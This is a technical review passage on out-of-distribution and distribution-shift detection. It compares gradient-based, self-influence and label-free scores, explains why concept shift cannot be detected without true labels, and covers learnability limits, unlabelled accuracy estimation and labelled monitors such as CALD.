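F is the average of the gradient's product with itself over images the model generates, whereas the Fisher matrix used earlier for classifiers averaged over the possible labels of one input. As in IF-COMP, the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which gradients are usually large. In the small model with one σ, F is 200, so the OOD images score about 75²/200 = 28, while ID images average 1. For a model with many parameters at their maximum-likelihood values, ID scores should in theory follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter.

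### One gradient norm per layer

The full matrix is far too large to use. The Glow model in these experiments has about 44 million parameters, and Dauncey and colleagues estimate that storing F would take 7,700 terabytes. They computed small parts of it and found that the diagonal entries were about five times the size of the others. They therefore treat the matrix of each layer as a multiple of the identity, which reduces the metric to an ordinary squared norm for each layer:

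f_j(x) = ‖∇_j log p(x)‖²

where ∇_j is the gradient with respect to the parameters of layer j. This is a crude approximation, since a layer with thousands of weights has thousands of off-diagonal entries for every diagonal one.

The norms differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a single norm over all parameters would mostly reflect a few layers. Dauncey and colleagues instead take the logarithm of each layer's norm and fit a normal distribution to it on held-out ID data, with mean m_j and standard deviation s_j. Apart from a constant, the anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the joint density:

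S(x) = Σ_j [(log f_j(x) − m_j)² / (2s_j²) + log s_j]

Suppose that log f averages 8 in one layer and −4 in another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A new input has the values 8 and −1. Its total squared norm is 2,981.3, compared with 2,981.0 for an average input, so the total barely distinguishes the two. The second layer's value, however, is six standard deviations above its mean and adds 18 to the score.

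Because the method squares the difference, it treats unusually small gradients as anomalous, as well as unusually large ones. It sums over the layers as if they were independent, although the gradient norms of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated.

### Changing how images are represented

Dauncey and colleagues give a further argument for the gradient. A density depends on the coordinates that describe the data, because stretching a region of the space spreads the same probability more thinly. If an invertible function T converts an image x to another representation t, then

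log p(t) = log p(x) − log |det ∂T/∂x|

The last term can differ from image to image. It ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension when Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the Glow experiment was only 1.08 bits per dimension, so the choice of colour coding can change which images look anomalous.

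The last term does not contain the model's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient, and the gradient is the same in both representations. This holds for one model expressed in two coordinate systems, but not for a second network trained from scratch on the converted images. It shows that the arbitrary choice of representation can't affect the gradient, but not that the gradient is a good detector.

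### Results on images

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN, these were CelebA (celebrity faces), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels). A full bound on the likelihood of one image takes a diffusion model about a minute, so they used only the last denoising step. The table gives AUROCs for single images:

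| Training data | OOD data | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradient | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.341 | 0.566 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.466 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.284 | 0.357 |
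| Mean of all 20 pairs | | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.726 |

With Glow, the gradient method beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs. With the diffusion model, the two methods' mean scores were close. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the likelihood failure well known, the diffusion model's gradients did little better than chance, while typicality scored 0.901.

Both methods had trouble when the training images were varied. Dauncey and colleagues argue that the benchmark is partly to blame, because no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32. That doesn't explain the result on faces, where CelebA images usually scored as more normal than ImageNet32's own test images (AUROC 0.300). The quality of the model also matters. With a VAE that generated poor images, the gradient method's AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.67.

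Scoring five images from the same source together raised Glow's mean AUROC to 0.969. This may be because the gradients of ID images partly cancel when summed, while those of OOD images accumulate. In the small model, the sum over five ID images has a standard deviation of about 32, while the sum over five OOD images is about −375. But a deployed system often can't form such groups because it receives unrelated inputs one at a time.

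A simpler correction to the likelihood sometimes works better. A 2020 method subtracts an estimate of the image's complexity, made with an ordinary image compressor. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST as the OOD data, Dauncey and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.998 for this method and 0.819 for a version of their own. With PixelCNN models, their version scored higher, at 0.979 compared with 0.967, although the two methods used slightly different networks.

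### Partly trained models

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, asked whether the layer-wise method needs a fully trained model. They trained Glow for 250 passes through each dataset and compared the final model with earlier checkpoints. Stopping early helped most clearly on SVHN, where the AUROC for single images on the four OOD datasets was between 0.956 and 0.985 after ten passes and between 0.909 and 0.938 after 250. They suggest that the method relies on low-level features such as colour and texture, which a model learns early.

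The results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that partly trained models outperform fully trained ones. Many of the differences are tiny, and in some cases the fully trained model did better. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and ImageNet32 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.589 after 100 passes and 0.700 at the end of training. The best checkpoint ranged from the first pass to the 150th, depending on the training data and on whether the detector scored one image or five, so a user without OOD examples would not know when to stop training.

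Their fully trained models also gave very different results from those of Dauncey and colleagues. For ImageNet32 against CelebA, the same method scored 0.9998 instead of 0.300, and for ImageNet32 against CIFAR-10 it scored 0.9996 instead of 0.438. ImageNet32 and CIFAR-10 are such similar collections of photographs that separating them almost perfectly suggests the detector found a difference in how the files were processed. Dauncey and colleagues warn that even the algorithm used to resize the images can affect such results.

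### Self-influence in variational autoencoders

Influence functions also work without labels if the loss doesn't use them. Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, adapted TracIn to VAEs. They look for the training examples that most reduce the loss of a test input, whereas with a classifier they would look for those that support the input's label. The loss involves a random draw from the encoder, so they average each gradient over 16 draws. They also tried Koh and Liang's Hessian-based method, but found it inaccurate for VAEs.

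One test of whether self-influence finds outliers used two VAEs, one trained on MNIST with 1,000 added EMNIST images and the other on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 added CelebA faces. The training images were sorted by self-influence, and the share of added images found was plotted against the share of the list examined. The area under this curve was 0.887 for MNIST and 0.760 for CIFAR-10. These areas are close to AUROCs because the added images made up only about 2% of each set. Only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images checked had more influence on themselves than any other image had on them, so that model may have fitted its data poorly.

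Myrtakis and colleagues had no such success with classifiers, perhaps because a classifier can assign all foreign images to one class, whereas a VAE has to reconstruct each one. The datasets and networks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. In both experiments, the foreign images were part of the training data, so the VAE result does not cover new inputs in deployment.

High self-influence did not always indicate a foreign image. Ordinary training images that were hard to recognise or had high contrast also had high self-influence, while those with simple shapes or plain backgrounds had low values. Self-influence also tended to rise with the loss. Kong and Chaudhuri show that for a kernel density estimator, a classical method that places a small bump of probability on every training point, self-influence ranks examples in exactly the reverse order of their likelihood, so it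 leads to the same errors as likelihood. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 might therefore give smooth, simple OOD images low self-influence, just as generative models give them high likelihood, but the experiment with faces does not test this.

### Language models and the missing answer

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If someone gives it a finished text, the text supplies every target. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, write the loss at position j as

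ℓ_j = −log p(x_j | x₁, …, x_{j−1})

This loss needs the next token x_j, which the text already contains, so one can average the losses over the text and differentiate the average without an annotator or a made-up label. The layer-wise method should therefore also work on documents, but Dauncey et al. and Montazeran and Köthe both leave language models to future work.

A prompt that needs an answer is different because it contains no target for that answer. In "Who wrote *Emma*?", the only targets are the words after the first, each predicted from the words before it. The gradient of the loss on these words can show that the wording is unusual, but not whether the model can answer correctly, since a question about an obscure fact may use very ordinary words. Scoring the answer requires a target, and the only one available is the model's own answer. That answer serves as a predicted label,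 which again works poorly when the model is confidently wrong.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, tested such a score on question answering. They treat the parameters as uncertain, with covariance matrix Σ around their trained values. The variance of the predicted probability p is then approximately gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of p. They assume that Σ is a multiple of the identity, which leaves ‖g‖² as the score. For an answer with several tokens, they average the tokens' probabilities first, so one backward pass is enough. They also use p(1 − p), which needs no gradient, as an estimate of the uncertainty that more training data would not remove.

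The gradient g of a probability p equals −p times the gradient of its loss ℓ = −log p, so ‖g‖² = p²‖∇ℓ‖². For the last layer of a model with two possible tokens and a feature vector of length 1, this equals 2p²(1 − p)². Whether or not the answer is right, the value is 0.125 when the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and about 0.0002 when the probability is 0.99.

Grünefeld and colleagues measured how well the scores predict whether an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, where plausible answers conflict, the combination of ‖g‖² and p(1 − p) had the highest mean AUROC of the methods they compared, but only 0.63. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it was near chance. They conclude that uncertainty about the parameters is most informative when plausible answers conflict. The last-layer formula is consistent with this, because conflicting answers should lower p, while a false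 fact the model has firmly learned would not.

These AUROCs measure how well wrong answers can be separated from right ones, so they are not evidence about OOD detection. Grünefeld and colleagues chose not to use OOD detection as a benchmark, because that would require assuming that inputs far from the training data always produce high uncertainty about the parameters.

One of their side experiments comes closer to it. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, then estimated Σ from posts in only one group of topics. When they estimated Σ from the computing groups, average uncertainty was 0.28 times its full-data value on computing posts and 1.88 times its full-data value on posts from the "talk" groups, after rescaling so that the four groups averaged 1. Grünefeld and colleagues consider this a bias and prefer the identity matrix for that reason. However,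 a detector with a trusted set of computing posts needs this pattern of low scores on the trusted topic and high scores elsewhere. They report only group averages, which don't show how well the score would separate individual posts.

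## Which changes in the data can no label-free score detect?

A label-free score depends only on the input and the model, so it can't detect a change that affects neither. In concept shift, for example, the same kinds of input keep arriving, but their correct labels change. Covariate shift and semantic shift, by contrast, both change the inputs.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a hospital model predicts whether patients will be readmitted, and gives a certain group of patients a readmission probability of 0.9. In one world, 90% of them return. In the other, nurses have started visiting patients at home, which the records don't mention, and only 40% return. The records and the model are identical in both worlds. With ‖h‖₁ = 1, the last-layer scores are as follows:

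| Average over the group | 90% return | 40% return |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the true label | 0.33 | 1.42 |
| Gradient norm with the true label | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Gradient norm with the predicted label | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GradNorm (uniform label) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ExGrad (average over labels) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Only the scores that use the true label differ between the two worlds. ExGrad assumes that labels follow the model's own probabilities. This is true in the first world, so ExGrad matches the true-label norm there. It has the same value in the second world, where the true-label norm is more than three times as large.

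The argument covers every label-free score, however complicated. If the inputs and the model are the same, anything computed from them is also the same, and the AUROC for telling the two worlds apart is exactly 0.5. Scoring a whole batch at once doesn't help, because the batches are also the same. A trusted set doesn't help either, because its labels date from before the change.

Concept shift often comes with some change in the inputs. If the hospital also began to admit older patients, a detector could respond to their age. But it would raise the same alarm if readmissions had not changed, so the alarm would show only that the patients were older.

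### Why predicted labels can't replace true ones

Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, states the same limit in terms of information. Take equal amounts of old and new data, and let Z record which of the two an example came from. If X is the input and Y its label, the information that the example carries about Z splits into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The input term, I(Z; X), measures how well the input alone reveals whether an example is old or new. The label term, I(Z; Y | X), measures how much the label adds once the input is known. If an image has the label "1" in the old data and always "2" in the new data, its label reveals the source completely. If the label comes from the model's prediction g(X), it is the same in both, and

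I(Z; g(X) | X) = 0

The model's predictions do reflect the labels it was trained on, but they contain nothing about the labels of the new data.

Oda tested the difference on MNIST by rotating the digits, which changes the inputs, or by exchanging the labels of some classes, which changes only the correct answers. The Mahalanobis distance rose with the rotation but did not change at all, however many labels were exchanged. To estimate the label term, Oda trained two small networks to predict an example's source, one from its features and the other from its features and true label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate stayed within about 0.01 of zero for all rotations and rose as more labels were exchanged.

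The method works on features instead of raw images, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and the encoder ignores colour. If the old data are mostly red and the new data mostly green, tomatoes with the same features will mostly be labelled ripe in the old data and unripe in the new, although no tomato's correct label has changed. Oda therefore has to assume that the features preserve the relation between inputs and labels.

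The information argument only rules out learning about the new labels from the input. It doesn't limit how well a score uses the information that the input does contain. For example, Oda advises adding the model's softmax probabilities to the features, which helps small networks estimate the label term even though those probabilities are computed from the input. Similarly, a gradient with a made-up label could be a better novelty score than the model's confidence, but it couldn't show whether the correct labels had changed.

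### New classes and changed lighting

Oda also compared label-free scores with a labelled monitor on CIFAR-10, treating five of the ten classes as known. Some batches contained ordinary images of the known classes, some contained images of those classes with altered lighting and colour, and some contained half their images from novel classes. Distinguishing novel classes from altered lighting matters in practice because a novel class calls for a new output, whereas changed lighting may need only an adjustment to how the network scales its inputs.

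The maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance all separated novel classes from ordinary images (AUROC 0.94 to 1.00) but not from altered images (0.50 to 0.57). The labelled monitor, which used the label term, separated novel classes from altered images with an AUROC of 0.99.

As Oda acknowledges, the comparison is unequal. The monitor receives the labels of a whole batch, while the other scores are designed for single inputs without labels. It also receives the label "other" for every image of a novel class. Only batches with novel classes contain this label, so counting it would probably work just as well.

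A better label-free score might be able to tell a photograph of a new kind of animal from a darkened photograph of a familiar one. The two images are different, so the two-world argument doesn't apply to them. Oda therefore goes too far in concluding that the experiment shows what label-free scores "structurally cannot separate". The three scores may have failed simply because each measures how unusual an image is, and both kinds of image are unusual.

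A second experiment, on CIFAR-100 with a larger pretrained network, supports this reading. The label-free scores detected novel classes with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.70 and separated them from altered images with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.68. They were weak detectors, but they still performed better than chance when the lighting changed. The labelled monitor reached 0.98, and some of its advantage may come from using batches. If scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, averaging them over 25 inputs from the same source raises an AUROC of 0.65 to about 0.97.

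### Formal limits on learning to detect OOD inputs

Even when OOD inputs look different from ID inputs, a detector has to learn the boundary between them without having seen any OOD inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on labelled ID data, approaches the best achievable error as the amount of data grows. The same error bound must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

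If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data can follow any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial set of classifiers. The main obstacle is overlap between the two. A handwritten letter O can look exactly like a zero, so a digit classifier must either accept some Os or reject some zeros. The better choice depends on how common letters are in deployment, and a training set of digits contains no information about that.

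Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- The set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. Standard neural networks generally satisfy this.
- For every possible input, some classifier in the set marks it as OOD.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the set can accept as ID.

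Intuitively, a finite training set leaves many possible inputs unseen, and the data don't show which of them are in-distribution. Under a similar theorem for AUROC, if the relevant VC dimension is 10, detection becomes unlearnable once there are about 1,500 possible inputs.

Detection can be learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite, but with a single ID class, the set of classifiers must contain nearly every way of dividing the inputs into ID and OOD. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of MNIST's size, so this result offers little practical help. A more useful result is that, when the number of ID distributions is finite, detection is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, one classifier can do almost as well as possible on both the ID data and all the OOD data that may occur.

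These are worst-case results, so they don't contradict the high AUROCs on particular benchmarks. They also depend on the definition of learnability. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider a weaker, non-uniform definition, which doesn't require one guarantee to cover every case, and several of the negative results become positive. Both papers are about training without OOD examples, not about scoring a deployed input without its label, so the limits apply to gradient scores and simpler scores alike.

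### The same inputs can imply different accuracies

A hospital may care more about whether its model is still accurate than about whether its patients have changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether accuracy can be determined from unlabelled data. The analysis assumes that the old inputs and labels and the new inputs are fully known, and it allows any classifier. Even then, accuracy on the new inputs can be determined only if further assumptions fix the probability of each label for each new input.

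Two common assumptions limit how the data can change. Under covariate shift, the label probabilities for each input stay the same, and the new inputs must lie within the range of the old ones. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The same inputs can fit both assumptions, so the inputs alone can't always show which one holds.

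Consider a medical test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. A simple classifier calls everyone with a positive test ill. Half of the old patients were ill, so 55% of them tested positive. Among the new patients, only 34% test positive:

| | Old patients | New patients, covariate shift | New patients, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 55% | 34% | 34% |
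| Ill among those who test positive | 82% | 82% | 53% |
| Ill among those who test negative | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 86.5% | 82% |

Accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other, although the test results are the same. Data from more unlabelled patients would only make the 34% estimate more precise.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless developed a method that estimates accuracy well on many benchmarks. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model was right on 85% of those examples, 85% of them lie above the threshold. If 70% of the new inputs do, the method predicts 70% accuracy. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on shifts that included corrupted images and new subpopulations. But Garg and colleagues point out that it must fail on some shifts, like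 every other method. The same is true of methods that estimate accuracy from gradients with predicted labels.

### Visible shifts and harmful shifts

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm about a change that does no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied this with tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples as input and predict labels for new rows without further training. They write the loss of accuracy as

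Δ = E[(r − 1) · m]

The average is over the old data. For each example, m is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and r is the example's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. Since m is 0 for examples the model gets right, only changes in the frequency of examples it gets wrong affect accuracy.

Suppose a model is always right on groups A and B and always wrong on group C, and the old data contain 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. If the proportions change to 10%, 80% and 10%, the change is easy to detect, but accuracy stays at 90%. A much smaller change, to 50%, 30% and 20%, lowers accuracy to 80%. A detector can't reliably distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones without information about where the model makes mistakes, which requires labels.

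Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, a monitor meant to come closer to measuring harm. It briefly fine-tunes the model's final layers to stay accurate on a small labelled ID set while disagreeing with the model's original predictions on an unlabelled batch. On an ID batch, the gradients of these two objectives tend to conflict, which keeps the loss on the labelled set high. On a strongly shifted batch, the gradients hardly interact, so the loss falls further. CALD flags a batch when this loss is unusually low.

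They compared CALD with 15 other scores on 14 datasets, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. The table averages the published results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts, at the threshold that allows 5% false alarms on ordinary data:

| Score | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
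| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| GradNorm | 86% | 42% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

With TabICL, a tabular foundation model, CALD caught as many harmful shifts as the maximum softmax probability and raised fewer false alarms, but it still raised an alarm on 43% of the harmless batches. The comparison favours CALD somewhat, because the researchers used known OOD data to choose its learning rate for each dataset, though they report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

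On a dataset for predicting people's income, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on the new data. The maximum softmax probability, nearest-neighbour distance and GradNorm raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did. On bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. These count as false alarms only because the drop was just below the cut-off.

Nguyen and colleagues exclude concept shift from CALD's scope, and their guarantee shows why. If the new inputs follow the old distribution and the settings are fixed in advance, the chance of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen false-alarm rate and K is the number of calibration batches. With their values of α = 0.05 and K = 50, this is about 7%. Concept shift doesn't change the input distribution, so the same limit applies even if every prediction has become wrong.

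### What a few labels restore

A small random sample of correct labels can reveal a large concept shift. In the hospital example, the model predicts readmission for every patient in the group, so it is right for 90% of them if there has been no shift and 40% if there has. Suppose staff follow up ten of these patients, chosen at random, and raise an alarm if fewer than seven have been readmitted. They will detect the shift about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time when there is none.

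Detecting a smaller change in accuracy takes more labels. In the medical-test example, the difference between 86.5% and 82% accuracy equals two standard errors only with about 300 labelled patients. These patients must be a random sample, because those flagged by a detector may not represent the rest. Garg and colleagues describe labelling new data as the straightforward way to measure accuracy, but note that it is expensive and slow, especially if the data keep changing.

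Late labels provide the same evidence once they arrive. Oda counts delayed outcomes and human judgements as genuine labels, along with labels derived from information outside the input, such as a second sensor. In a test with abrupt changes in the correct labels, a simple rule that responded to jumps in the labelled loss led to an accuracy of 0.848, about the same as Oda's more elaborate method (0.847). A rule based on input novelty never reacted to the label changes, and accuracy was 0.686. However, the loss rule did about five percentage points worse than Oda's method on data with gradual and recurring changes.

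Even with labels, it may be impossible to tell why accuracy has fallen. Oda's companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), shows that a large input term limits the label term, because the two together can't exceed ln 2, or 1 on the normalised scale. When Oda rotated CIFAR-100 images by 15 to 60 degrees, the input term rose to about 0.99, which left at most 0.01 for the label term. When the old and new inputs have so little in common, one can't check whether similar inputs still have the same labels, so a low label term is inconclusive. One can still use the new labels to measure how often the model is wrong.
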